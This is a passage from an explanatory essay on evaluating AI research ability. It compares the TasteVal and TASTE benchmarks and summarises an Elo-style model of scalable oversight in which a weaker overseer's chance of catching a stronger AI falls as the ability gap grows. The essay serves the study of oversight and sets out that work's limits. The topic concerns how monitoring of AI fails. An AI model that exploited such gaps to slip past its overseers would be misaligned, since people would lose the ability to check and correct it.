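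Running the experiments avoids the need for experts to agree on the right answer. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model chose the experiments and interpreted them, a separate coding agent ran them, and the final result determined the score. Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the baseline. To reach the same result, the experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental computing as Claude Opus 5.5, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37 times.

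Models therefore look better than experts in *TasteVal* and worse in *TASTE*. The benchmarks cover different parts of research, since *TasteVal* fixes the problem in advance and *TASTE* tests the choice of problem and approach. Still, *TasteVal* could show that the experts were not the best judges available, which *TASTE* could not do because its answer key consisted of the experts' opinions.

In principle, someone could run the *TASTE* proposals too. Each describes a four-month project with a computing budget of $15,000 a month, so running all 50 in the benchmark would cost up to $3 million, plus researchers' pay. The results would settle many of the disagreements about which techniques work, but not whether a successful project made future AI any safer. Bowkis and colleagues consider it too dangerous to wait and find out.

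### Extrapolating from the gap in ability

Testers could also measure how judges do against AI systems that are slightly ahead of them, then extend the trend to systems that are far ahead. Engels and colleagues (2025) treat oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI, and give each player a rating on the Elo scale used in chess. The chance that the overseer wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((AI's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

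so an AI rated 400 points higher wins ten games for every one it loses. The ratings are for the particular oversight task. In their model, a player's rating at the task rises in a straight line with its general ability, except that it is flat among players too weak to do the task at all and among players so strong that extra ability no longer helps.

If the slope of that line is one half for both players, a gap of 400 points in general ability becomes a gap of 200 points at the task, and the overseer wins 24% of the time. At a gap of 800 points in general ability, the overseer wins 9% of the time. A tester who had measured only the smaller gaps could calculate the 9% without an answer key for the stronger system's work.

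The calculation assumes that the straight line holds at gaps nobody has tested. If human judges can no longer follow an argument beyond some level of difficulty, their success could drop suddenly at one of those gaps, and measurements at smaller gaps would not reveal this in advance. The players in Engels and colleagues' games were also language models, and every game had a definite winner. Applying the curve to people who judge research plans assumes that they would fail at the same rate on work where nobody can say who won.
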